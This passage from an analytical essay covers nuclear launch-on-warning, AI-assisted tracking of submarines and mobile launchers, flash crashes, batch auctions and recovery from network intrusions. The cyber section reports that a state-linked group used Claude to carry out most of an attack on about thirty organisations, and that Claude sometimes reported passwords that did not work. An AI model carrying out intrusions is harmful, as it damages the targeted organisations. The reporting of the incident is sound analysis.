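Lowther and Williams find such incidents reassuring because some other safeguard always worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan has called the difficulty of interpreting them "the catch 22 of close calls", because a false alarm that ends well may show either that the safeguards are sound or that the country has been lucky.

The best argument against taking missiles off alert is that in a crisis, each side would race to make its missiles ready again and might be tempted to attack before the other had finished. The Obama administration rejected the idea for land-based missiles in 2010 for this reason. Crews who rarely practised might also make more mistakes. The risk of a race is a convincing objection for silos, where each side would be watching the other's maintenance trucks, but a much weaker one for hidden submarines. Britain has kept its submarines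 at several days' notice for years without causing such a race.

### Removing the reason to launch early

In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Christopher Ford (2010), a former State Department official, separates the risk of deliberate nuclear attack from the risk of accidental nuclear war. Taking missiles off alert reduces the risk of accidental war but may increase the risk of deliberate attack. Ford would keep the ability to launch on warning but remove the incentive to use it. He would do this by building command and communications systems that can survive an attack, and by defending the country against missiles, so that a president could credibly ride out a strike.

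Ford wants to reduce what the United States would lose by waiting instead of launching on warning. His approach doesn't require a treaty or inspections, and nobody would have to race to put missiles back on alert. It also keeps Russian planners uncertain, as Lowther and Williams want.

The weak part of his plan is missile defence, which could push a weaker rival such as China to acquire more warheads and prepare to launch them faster. Better communications would threaten other countries much less. They would also help a president carry out an attack, but the United States can already carry one out in peacetime.

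Leaving the missiles ready also means a frightened president could still launch them by mistake. Ford, writing in 2010, relies partly on better relations to make officials more sceptical of warnings. Washington and Moscow were then discussing a joint centre for sharing early-warning data. Relations have since become much worse, so preventing a mistaken launch depends more on the command system.

### Sentinel, Columbia and the command system

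The United States is replacing almost all of its nuclear forces, and much of the money is going into silos. The Sentinel missile is due to replace Minuteman at an estimated cost of $141 billion. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that this is about 81 per cent above the original estimate and that Sentinel is delayed by at least four years, so some Minutemen will have to serve until at least 2050. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old silos and copper cables, but it now has to rebuild the silos and lay more than 7,500 miles of fibre-optic cable.

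A new missile in a fixed silo has the same problem as the old one. The Obama administration considered a mobile missile to give presidents more time to decide, but kept the silos. Sentinel could slightly increase the losses from waiting. It may carry two warheads, and the Air Force is reportedly considering prefabricated concrete silos, which would be cheaper but probably weaker.

The 12 Columbia-class submarines, which will cost nearly $130 billion, would do more to make it safe to decide later. An electric motor will make them quieter than the present Ohio class, and their reactors will never need refuelling. But each has 16 missile tubes instead of the Ohio's 20. At the same average of 4.5 warheads per missile, eight Columbia boats at sea would carry 576 warheads, compared with 720 on eight Ohio boats. The Navy could make up the difference by raising the average to between five and six,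 since each missile can hold eight.

The more immediate problem is that the first Columbia is about 17 months late and may not reach the Navy until March 2029. Kristensen and colleagues expect about three years of trials after that, which would push the first patrol past its planned date of 2031. The oldest Ohio boats are due to start retiring in 2027. The Navy is preparing to extend the lives of up to five, but its long-term plan so far includes only one extension. If it stops at one, the fleet will fall below 12 boats for about three years. Britain's experience suggests that the remaining crews would then face longer patrols.

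Progress on command and control is harder to judge because so much of it is secret. In 2018 Blair and colleagues found 1950s technology still in use and responsibility scattered across the Pentagon. Strategic Command opened a centre in 2019 to coordinate the work. Chambers and colleagues warned that the new system would have to work in regional wars as well as survive a massive attack, and that there might not be enough money for both. Many countries now use AI somewhere in their nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda assume that it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not with decisions to launch.

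By the estimate above, a command system likely to fail could leave fewer usable warheads than the loss of most of the silos would. Yet Blair and colleagues complain that the armed services underinvest in communications that serve the whole country rather than a single service. Sentinel, an Air Force programme, has strong support in Congress, which authorised $3.8 billion for it in the 2026 defence bill, $1.2 billion more than the administration had requested.

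## Tracking submarines and mobile missiles with sensors and AI

After the large Russian attack described above, the United States would have about 822 warheads left, 720 of them on submarines that Russia had failed to find. Russia, China and North Korea also rely on hiding missiles, which they carry on trucks. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes a successful disarming strike as "nearly impossible", partly because an attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are. Cheaper satellites, new undersea sensors and software that can search their data could make them easier to find. Waiting to respond would then become more dangerous for every state that depends on hiding its weapons.

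### From detection to destruction

An attacker who wants to destroy hidden weapons has to:

1. detect something that might be a submarine or a missile launcher;
2. identify it, ruling out whales, fishing boats, ordinary trucks and decoys;
3. track it continuously, or find it again whenever it disappears;
4. pass its position to the people who will fire;
5. hit it before it moves too far;
6. do this to nearly all the targets at once, so that the rest cannot retaliate.

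The attacker's failures compound across these steps, as the retaliating side's losses did across Wohlstetter's six hurdles. If each of the first five steps works 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given target 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). For a 99 per cent chance of destroying it, each step would have to work about 99.8 per cent of the time. AI should help most with detection and identification, which involve searching large amounts of data. It can do less about a missile's flight time or how badly radio travels through seawater.

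### How far a target can move

A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 20 kilometres in half an hour. If an attacker knows where it started but not which way it went, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres (π × 20²). A submarine moving at 5 knots, or just over 9 km/h, covers 4.6 kilometres in the same time and could be anywhere in about 67 square kilometres.

Suppose a warhead of several hundred kilotons wrecks any unprotected truck launcher within 5 kilometres, which is a reasonable round figure. Each warhead covers 79 square kilometres, a sixteenth of the launcher's circle.

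| Time between last fix and explosion | Area a launcher could be in (km²) | Warheads needed to match that area | Area a submarine could be in (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 314 | 4 | 17 |
| 30 minutes | 1,257 | 16 | 67 |
| 2 hours | 20,106 | 256 | 1,078 |

(An attacker would need somewhat more, because circles have to overlap to leave no gaps.)

The area grows with the square of the delay, so a more recent location greatly reduces the number of warheads needed. Attacking 200 launchers, roughly the Russian number, would take 3,200 warheads after a 30-minute delay and 800 after 15 minutes. The earlier estimate put 1,120 warheads in American silos and submarines at sea, so halving the delay would turn an impossible attack into one that planners could at least consider.

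The delay includes the missile's flight, about half an hour from the United States to Russia, and the time needed to aim it. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, cite a 1988 American analysis that found new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. In twelve minutes of aiming and thirty of flight, a launcher could travel 28 kilometres, and the area it could reach would equal the area destroyed by 31 warheads. To do better, an attacker would have to fire from nearby, correct the weapon's aim in flight or keep an aircraft overhead. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that AI could help locate such targets but stress that a disarming strike has to work in real time.

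Terrain can help the attacker. A Soviet SS-25 mobile missile weighed more than 100 tons, according to Long and Green, and could use only certain roads. After half an hour on a single road with no turn-offs, it would be somewhere along a 40-kilometre stretch, which four warheads could cover.

These figures also assume that the launcher starts driving as soon as the attack begins, which its crew will do only if someone warns them. Early warning is therefore useful for moving launchers to safety, even if no one fires a missile in response. If the alarm is false, moving the launchers wastes some fuel, much as an unnecessary take-off did for RAND's bombers.

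Submarines survive because an attacker seldom locates them. After a day at 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere in 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England. Once found, it should be easier to hit than a mobile missile launcher because it is slower. If a warhead could sink a submarine from 2 kilometres away, five or six would cover roughly the 67 square kilometres.

### A few misses are enough

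If m is the chance of missing each target and n is the number of targets, the chance of destroying them all is (1 − m)ⁿ, provided the misses are independent.

| Chance of missing each target | Chance of destroying all 8 submarines | Chance of destroying all 200 launchers | Launchers surviving on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 92% | 13% | 2 |
| 5% | 66% | 1 in 28,000 | 10 |
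| 10% | 43% | less than 1 in a billion | 20 |

A single surviving American submarine would have about 90 warheads, so attacking all eight would be reckless even with a 92 per cent chance of sinking every one.

An attacker would have to find practically every launcher unless its missile defences could stop the warheads fired by the few it missed. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an independent blog post, pimpale writes that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If ten Russian launchers survived and fired three warheads each, those interceptors would stop about 20 of the 30. pimpale thinks AI could make weapons so much cheaper to design and build that a superpower could afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space, perhaps in the mid-2030s.

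The table understates the chance of destroying every target if the targets share a weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of breaking the code that all the launchers use to report their positions, and finds every launcher if it succeeds and none if it fails. The chance of missing any given launcher is still 10 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 200 is 90 per cent.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, warn that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be destabilising, because they leave fewer targets for improving sensors and weapons. The table's formula supports this when misses are independent. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of missing each launcher has a 13 per cent chance of destroying all of 200 launchers and a 61 per cent chance of destroying all of 50. Gottemoeller (2021), who was the chief American negotiator of New START,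 thinks in *The Standstill Conundrum* that extra missiles could be exposed as soon as a state deployed them. She would be right if the attacker had found a weakness that all the missiles shared. In that case a state would do better to hide its weapons in several different ways than to build more of the same kind.

### Listening for submarines

Navies have mostly found submarines by passive sonar, listening for the noise of machinery and propellers. In deep water, sound bends back towards the depth where it travels slowest, which keeps it in a layer where it can cross hundreds of miles with little loss. During the Cold War, the United States exploited this with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed.

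Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. SOSUS gave their rough position, and American attack submarines then followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American boats collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following. Lieber and Press say that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. At the time, many civilian experts thought missile submarines were close to invulnerable. This is the best historical evidence that a hidden force can be exposed for years without the public knowing.

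In the 1970s the Soviet Union built submarines with longer-range missiles and kept them near home, in shallow waters where sound does not travel as far. The US Navy responded with long microphone arrays towed behind ships, temporary seabed networks and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. He may well have been right, but he did not claim that he could have sunk them all, and nobody tested what he did claim.

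Submarines have since become much quieter. In open water, where sound spreads in every direction, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. If AI let a navy recognise a signal a tenth as strong as before, each microphone could detect a submarine about three times farther away and so cover ten times the area. A shipbuilder could cancel this gain by making submarines ten times quieter. But navies keep submarines for 30 or 40 years and can update detection software in minutes, so the navy searching for submarines may gain an advantage before the next class enters service.

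The US Navy tried such software near Hawaii in July 2026, as Peck (2026) describes in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*. Helicopters dropped floating microphones, called sonobuoys, that fed data to a Lockheed Martin system. When the system picked up a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model in less than five minutes and sent an update to the helicopter. Crews could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. These results improve how much sound a crew can handle and how fast the system learns, but the published figures do not include how often it found a submarine or at what distance.

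If each microphone could detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away, covering the roughly 41 million square kilometres of the North Atlantic would take about 130,000 of them, or 13,000 with the tenfold gain. A 1,000-kilometre line across a narrow passage would take only about 50. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects sensors in such passages to give early or real-time warning of submarines going through. Someone would still have to follow the submarine afterwards, and a submarine that stays near home or sails straight into open ocean may never cross the line.

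Britain is spending £90 million on underwater drones, sensors and AI to track Russian submarines (Schuler, 2026, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*). Shephard's *Unsettled waters in the North* reports that changes in the Arctic are making submarines harder to detect there, and that navies want more sensors and live models of how sound travels underwater.

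### Wakes, magnetism and underwater drones

Active sonar can find a silent submarine. A ship sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo to work out the distance. An echo that returns after 20 seconds comes from about 15 kilometres away. But the sound weakens both on the way out and on the way back, and the submarine's crew can hear the pulse and know that someone is searching.

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft flying nearby can measure the distortion. Quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to make very fine measurements, could detect weaker distortions. Gottemoeller had long doubted that anyone could make the sea transparent, but progress in quantum sensing made her wonder whether it was possible. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive would work only ten times as far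 away, for example at 5 kilometres instead of 500 metres, and only if it could also filter out natural magnetic noise.

A moving submarine also disturbs the water. Radar cannot penetrate far into seawater, but radar satellites might detect faint patterns where the wake reaches the surface. Wind, waves and ships make patterns too, and a slow, deep submarine leaves very little trace. There is no public evidence that magnetic, quantum or wake detection can follow a quiet submarine across an ocean.

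Drones could bring sensors closer to submarines. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, quotes two think-tank experts who differ about how much this will matter. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution points to basic physical limits on underwater drones' range, speed and communication. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute expects the seabed to become more transparent as countries deploy more drones. American experience so far supports Jones's view, since Boeing's large Orca drone is about five years late. China has displayed several types, but Jones says outsiders cannot tell whether they work.

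Limited energy is a large part of why drones struggle to trail submarines. A nuclear-powered submarine can keep going for months, while a drone that runs on a battery cannot. The power needed to push a vessel through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone that doubles its speed to keep up with a submarine drains its battery about eight times as fast.

Communication may be harder still. A drone that has found a submarine must come up to use radio, or send a sound signal that carries little data and may reveal the drone. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Jones and David Victor, concludes that physics keeps the seas "far from transparent" for now. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), they think that the same physics sharply limits undersea "kill webs", in which AI would connect many sensors and weapons, and that stealth will matter more than connections.

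Jones and Victor make a strong case about the open ocean, but it is weaker near a coast or a narrow passage, where sensors can send data by cable, as SOSUS did. Eaglen may therefore be right about some waters long before she is right about the Atlantic or the Pacific. That would hurt China more than Britain, because China's submarines are noisy and would probably stay close to home.

### The hunt for mobile launchers

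In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's Scud launchers, and nobody could confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile one. Sceptics often cite this as proof that mobile launchers are safe, but Long and Green think it is a poor guide to nuclear war. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places. Iraqi crews used telephone lines and couriers, so there were few radio signals to intercept. The aircraft also had to find each launcher's exact position, whereas a nuclear warhead can miss by kilometres and still destroy its target.

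A Soviet mobile missile travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, who talked to one another and to headquarters by radio. Satellites could locate a transmission to within several kilometres. If analysts could also decode the messages and had learned over the years which place each code name meant, they might know exactly where a launcher was.

How well this worked is still secret. Censors blacked out the two pages on the effort in an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. A 1985 order by Reagan led to the goal of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force, according to the same history. Even if the Americans had achieved this, 25 to 50 per cent would have survived. Soviet planners seem to have counted on only about 15 per cent surviving.

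Satellites have improved greatly since then. Gottemoeller describes commercial networks that can photograph the same place several times a day and use infrared and other sensors to see through darkness and cloud. These networks are excellent for learning where launchers usually go, but too slow for hitting one on the move. If they take a picture every four hours, the latest is two hours old on average, and it would take 256 warheads to hit an area as large as the one the launcher could have reached. Drones can watch continuously, but the defender may shoot them down. Gottemoeller expects the United States, Russia and China to lose the ability to hide their retaliatory forces at about the same time, 20 to 25 years after 2021.

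Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, together with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, can already track and destroy moving targets that were previously too hard to follow. He compares this to car insurers that offer a discount to customers who install a phone app. The insurer can use the app's data to learn a driver's habits and tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Software might likewise learn a missile unit's routines and predict its position from a few clues.

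The comparison explains how scattered data can reveal a pattern, but it leaves out an opponent's efforts to avoid being tracked. Motorists carry the app willingly and do not send out decoy cars to confuse the insurer, while a missile crew can leave its phones at the base. An insurer can also misjudge one driver in a hundred without much harm.

Recognising launchers is difficult even without deception. Suppose satellites photograph 10,000 large vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. Software that recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles would report 19 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.1 per cent would reduce them to about ten. AI could make such an improvement quickly, and the attacker would then waste far fewer warheads.

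The most recent wartime evidence comes from Iran, where the United States and Israel say they destroyed hundreds of mobile launchers in 2025 and early 2026. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) calls the lesson uncertain, because outsiders do not know how many of those launchers were camouflaged in the field and how many were in bases. The attackers could also fly over Iran fairly freely, which they could not expect to do over Russia or China. And they were still hunting launchers while Iran fired missiles, whereas a disarming strike would have to destroy the launchers before they fired. Still, the campaign is a reason not to rely only on evidence from the 1991 Gulf War.

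### Staying hidden

A defender can make every step harder for the attacker. For example, if each launcher has four convincing decoys, the attacker must aim at five objects instead of one. With a 15-minute delay, the attacker would then need 4,000 warheads instead of 800 for 200 launchers. As with the MX shelters, this works only while the attacker cannot recognise the decoys.

38 North expects North Korea to add launchers and decoys, and perhaps to replace large underground bases with many small bunkers. The United States also has to protect its conventional missile launchers in the Pacific, and *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) suggests that interfering with Chinese surveillance may be crucial to their survival.

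Radio silence protects a launcher but makes it harder to command. Long and Green point out that a crew without radio would have to wait longer for orders, unless its commander already had authority to fire. Few governments want to delegate that authority, so most crews will probably keep talking to headquarters at least occasionally.

Mobility also protects only the launchers that have left their bases. Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, as the post by pimpale emphasises, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to find only the submarines at sea. Keeping some launchers permanently in the field would help, but it would cause more accidents and wear. Sending them out only in a crisis would reduce both problems, but the other side may take it for preparation to attack.

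The post's author argues that a country well ahead in AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another, and might be ready to strike within two to five years of gaining a large enough lead. This is possible, but the post also concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. The attacker would need satellites, interceptors and realistic tests, and faster software speeds up only part of that work. (Whether nuclear weapons would restrain a country with such a lead is a question for the discussion of the AI race.)

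Gottemoeller proposes three kinds of agreement. States could declare one another's retaliatory forces off limits as targets, exchange information about them to make their behaviour more predictable, or limit particular technologies and weapons. Technology limits look the least promising, because the sensors that find missile launchers and submarines also have ordinary military uses. Britain wants its new network to protect undersea cables as well as track submarines. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving such sensors for conventional war whatever it decides about nuclear strategy. A promise not to follow missile submarines would not restrict the sensors, but a country could be sure of catching a violation only if it detected the submarine following its own.

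### When leaders fear exposure

A leader has to decide whether to wait without knowing that the submarines are safe, so the decision depends on how safe the leader believes they are. In the British example, a prime minister who saw a 1 per cent chance of losing the submarine had to be 99 per cent sure of an attack before launching. If reports of new sensors raised that estimate to 20 per cent, the threshold would fall to 83 per cent. A prime minister who was 90 per cent sure of an attack should then fire instead of waiting, even if the submarine was as safe as before.

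Such fears are hard to disprove. A lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because a navy that could track its rival's submarines would keep that ability secret. Companies that sell sonar also have a strong incentive to advertise how well it works, and foreign planners see those claims.

States may respond to better tracking in ways that make a crisis worse. Gottemoeller warns that forces that used to be safe could face the same "use or lose" pressure as missiles in silos and have to stay on high alert. North Korea might send its launchers into the field earlier, which 38 North notes could look like escalation. Bracken's earlier study, *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020), predicted more dangerous crises and larger arsenals, because states can build more weapons to make up for their being easier to find. China's new silos and warning satellites may partly be such a response.

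Better tracking would not necessarily force leaders to decide within minutes again. Suppose that in a long conventional war each of eight missile submarines has a 2 per cent chance of being sunk on any given day. On average, between six and seven would be left after ten days and between four and five after thirty. A president could not safely wait for months, and might worry that the enemy was destroying the nuclear force gradually on purpose. But waiting one more day would lose about a sixth of a submarine on average, which is a poor reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. The pressure to fire within minutes would return only if an enemy could find nearly all the submarines and strike them at the same time.

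## Stock exchanges and computer networks: keeping time for people where machines act first

Submarines can give leaders days or weeks to decide, but some contests are over before anyone notices them. Trading firms race to buy shares within millionths of a second, and an intruder can spread through a company's network while its security staff are still reading the first alert. People have kept some control in both cases, because stock exchanges can slow every trader down and companies can prepare to rebuild whatever an attack destroys.

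### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines the market where the trouble began, which trades E-mini contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so heavier trading by others made the program sell faster. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

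The firms that normally buy contracts and quickly resell them could not absorb so many, and together they never held more than 6,000. By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each day. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

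The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Five seconds is too short for most people to decide anything. The pause probably worked by giving buyers, many of them using programs, time to enter new orders before the next sale pushed the price down again. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the days before, which suggests that the market ran short of buyers and that the firms' programs had not malfunctioned.

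After the crash, American regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far, which give people time to look for a mistake. A committee of academics and regulators proposed keeping them, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The Taiwan Stock Exchange postpones a trade if its price would be more than 3.5 per cent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes.

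Trading halts can also cause a rush to sell. In January 2016 China began closing its stock markets for the day whenever the main index fell 7 per cent. The rule closed the markets twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended it. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the markets closed. Investors had their own "use or lose" problem, because those who waited might be unable to sell.

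### What a millisecond is worth

Trading halts deal with emergencies, but traders compete on speed all day. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe a cable between New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a price gap between the E-mini and a fund that follows the same index fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from exploiting one hardly changed, so faster equipment affected who got the money without reducing the amount available.

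Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.00, and news arrives that makes them worth $10.05. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, but a trading firm's order to buy reaches the exchange one millisecond earlier. Under continuous trading, the exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the firm buys the shares and gains $50 at the dealer's expense.

Now suppose the exchange collects orders for one second and then matches them all at a single price. The firm's lead matters only if the auction closes during the millisecond between the two messages. If news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000.

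| How often the exchange matches orders | Chance that a 1-millisecond lead matters | Average gain from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Certain | $50 |
| Every 2 milliseconds | 1 in 2 | $25 |
| Every tenth of a second | 1 in 100 | 50 cents |
| Every second | 1 in 1,000 | 5 cents |
| Every 5 seconds | 1 in 5,000 | 1 cent |

Even when the dealer is too late, other firms have usually seen the same news. In an auction they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.05 and leaves little profit for any of them.

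Under continuous trading, the dealer loses money even if no other firm is faster. If ten equally fast firms react to the news and one of them is the dealer, the dealer loses the race nine times in ten. Dealers charge everyone slightly more to cover these losses. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, and that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. They found about one race a minute in each large London share, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

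Budish and colleagues compare spending on speed to a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would all be better off if none paid for faster links, but a firm that alone refused to pay would lose to the others. Budish and colleagues proposed holding an auction every second, and the version of their paper published in 2015 suggests every tenth of a second.

Some exchanges have tried delaying orders instead. IEX, an American exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 millionths of a second, and its own computers can update the prices of certain resting orders in the meantime. An equal delay for everyone does not change who arrives first. According to *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair ways to match orders, a fixed delay protects dealers only if it applies to the traders who accept their offers and not to the dealers. Random delays still leave faster firms with an advantage. If the exchange delays each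 order by up to 2 milliseconds at random, a firm with a 1-millisecond lead still wins seven times out of eight, and it can improve its odds by sending several copies of the order.

### Evidence and objections

The best evidence on auctions comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange switched in March 2020 from an auction every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared its 100 largest shares with similar Korean ones, partly to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic. Dealers' losses from prices moving against them just after a trade rose by 36.4 per cent, consistent with the increase that Budish and colleagues' theory predicts. Other parts of the cost of trading fell, so the total rose by only 5.1 per cent. Less heavily traded shares showed no net change in trading cost.

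Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion, finding that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and trading became cheaper. Its figures call for some caution, because Citadel Securities earns its money as a dealer in continuous markets and Indriawan and colleagues found a slight fall in the number on offer. But a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues also supports the switch to continuous trading, at least for small and medium-sized companies. According to Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the study found that these companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, though individual investors in smaller shares lost more. These studies don't show how auctions every second or tenth of a second would perform, since Taiwan's were five to fifty times further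 apart.

In *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, Aldridge (2026) uses a mathematical model and finds auctions worse overall than continuous trading, mainly because even the most impatient traders have to wait half an interval on average, but also because some orders go unfilled. With one auction a second, the average wait is half a second, which matters to a trading program but hardly to a pension fund. The European evidence is a bigger problem for supporters of auctions. In a 2019 review, regulators found that 99.9 per cent of orders in Europe's periodic auctions took their price from another market, so these auctions could not replace the continuous trading they depended on for prices.

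Auctions this frequent would leave no time for a person to approve each trade. But a firm would lose less by being slightly slower, and Budish and colleagues think programmers would then have less reason to skip error checks. Preventing violent price swings is a different problem. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) calculates that auctions would need to be between five minutes and an hour apart to substantially reduce the effect of large trades.

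Major exchanges had not adopted frequent auctions as their main system when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the idea. One reason may be that exchanges earn fees on volume, and volume rose in Taiwan after its exchange switched from auctions to continuous trading. Traders may be less attached to continuous markets than exchanges are. In April 2026 the European regulator reported that trading had shifted away from continuous markets between 2022 and 2025, partly towards auctions.

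### Riding out an intrusion

A company under attack can't ask anyone to slow the attacker down. Intruders usually get into one machine, often with a stolen password, and use it to reach others. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2026 that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to another in 2025, down from 48 minutes a year earlier, and that the fastest took 27 seconds.

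AI can now do much of the work of breaking into computer networks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about thirty organisations. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, at times making several requests a second, while people made a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

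One defense against a fast-moving intruder is software that reacts just as fast. Another is to limit the damage the intruder can do before people respond, starting with segmentation, which divides a network into parts and strictly controls what passes between them. Suppose an intruder controls one machine in a network of 10,000 and doubles its total every five minutes. It controls 64 machines after half an hour, about 4,100 after an hour and all of them after 67 minutes. If the network is divided into 50 closed segments of 200 machines each, the intruder controls all of its segment after about 38 minutes and cannot spread further. A security team that responds after two hours then loses no more machines than one that responds after 40 minutes, unless the intruder has found a way into another segment.

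Offline backups are copies of data that no machine on the network can alter, so an intruder who controls every computer still can't erase them. Companies need to keep several from different dates, because the latest may contain the intruder's software.

Staff also need to practise restoring everything, in the right order and on clean machines. The system that checks passwords usually has to be restored first because other programs depend on it. During a rehearsal, they may discover, for example, that the only copy of the recovery plan is on a server that an attack would destroy.

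In 2017, destructive Russian software called NotPetya spread through the shipping company Maersk's network within minutes. It wiped every copy of the database that controlled access to the network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine. With that copy, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. A planned offline backup would have served the same purpose without relying on luck.

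Recovery is often slower. In a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, 53 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware said they had fully recovered within a week, up from 35 per cent a year earlier. An attack that began at the end of August 2025 stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover's factories for about five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A carmaker can survive such a stoppage, with difficulty, but a hospital can do so only if its staff can treat patients without their usual computers.

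Backups also don't help against theft. Restoring a stolen file doesn't take the information back from the thief, so organisations that hold valuable secrets still have good reason to respond quickly.

### What can wait

Good recovery plans do not remove the need for all automatic responses. They reduce the number of decisions that have to be automatic.

| Decision | Harm if the alarm is false | Harm from waiting if it is real | Who should decide |
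|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one office computer | An hour or two of lost work | The intruder may reach other machines within minutes | Software |
| Shut down a factory's network | Days of lost production | Large, but smaller if the network is segmented | A manager on call, within minutes |
| Restore from backups | Loss of recent work | More days without service | Managers and engineers, over hours or days |
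| Retaliate against the attacker | Possible conflict with an innocent country | Usually small | Political leaders, over weeks |

The rule for launching on warning implies that software should disconnect an office computer even on weak evidence, because a mistaken disconnection does little harm and is easy to reverse. But many mistaken disconnections at once can do serious harm, and an attacker who knows what triggers the software could make a company disconnect its own machines. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's defensive software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

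Retaliation can usually wait, because it does not repair the damage and investigators need time to identify the attacker. The case for speed is strongest while an attack is still spreading. Disabling the server directing the attack might save other victims, and an hour later the attacker may have moved to another one. But the server directing the attack may belong to a hospital or university that the attacker has also broken into. A government could let officials block traffic from it at once but require a minister's approval before anyone damages it.

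### Who can slow the contest down

An exchange can slow trading because it controls the only place where the trades happen. It can stop every participant at the same instant, so no trader who pauses loses out to a rival who keeps trading. It can also cancel trades afterwards. But it controls only its own market. During the flash crash, individual shares kept falling after E-mini trading stopped.

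A company needs no such authority to prepare for recovery. It can divide its network and store backups without its attackers' consent and without knowing who they are. But it has to pay for this itself, and its preparations do not slow the attack.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, thinks nobody can halt a battle the way regulators can halt trading in a share. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned of a "flash war" in which automated weapons on both sides react to one another and escalate a fight before people can stop it.

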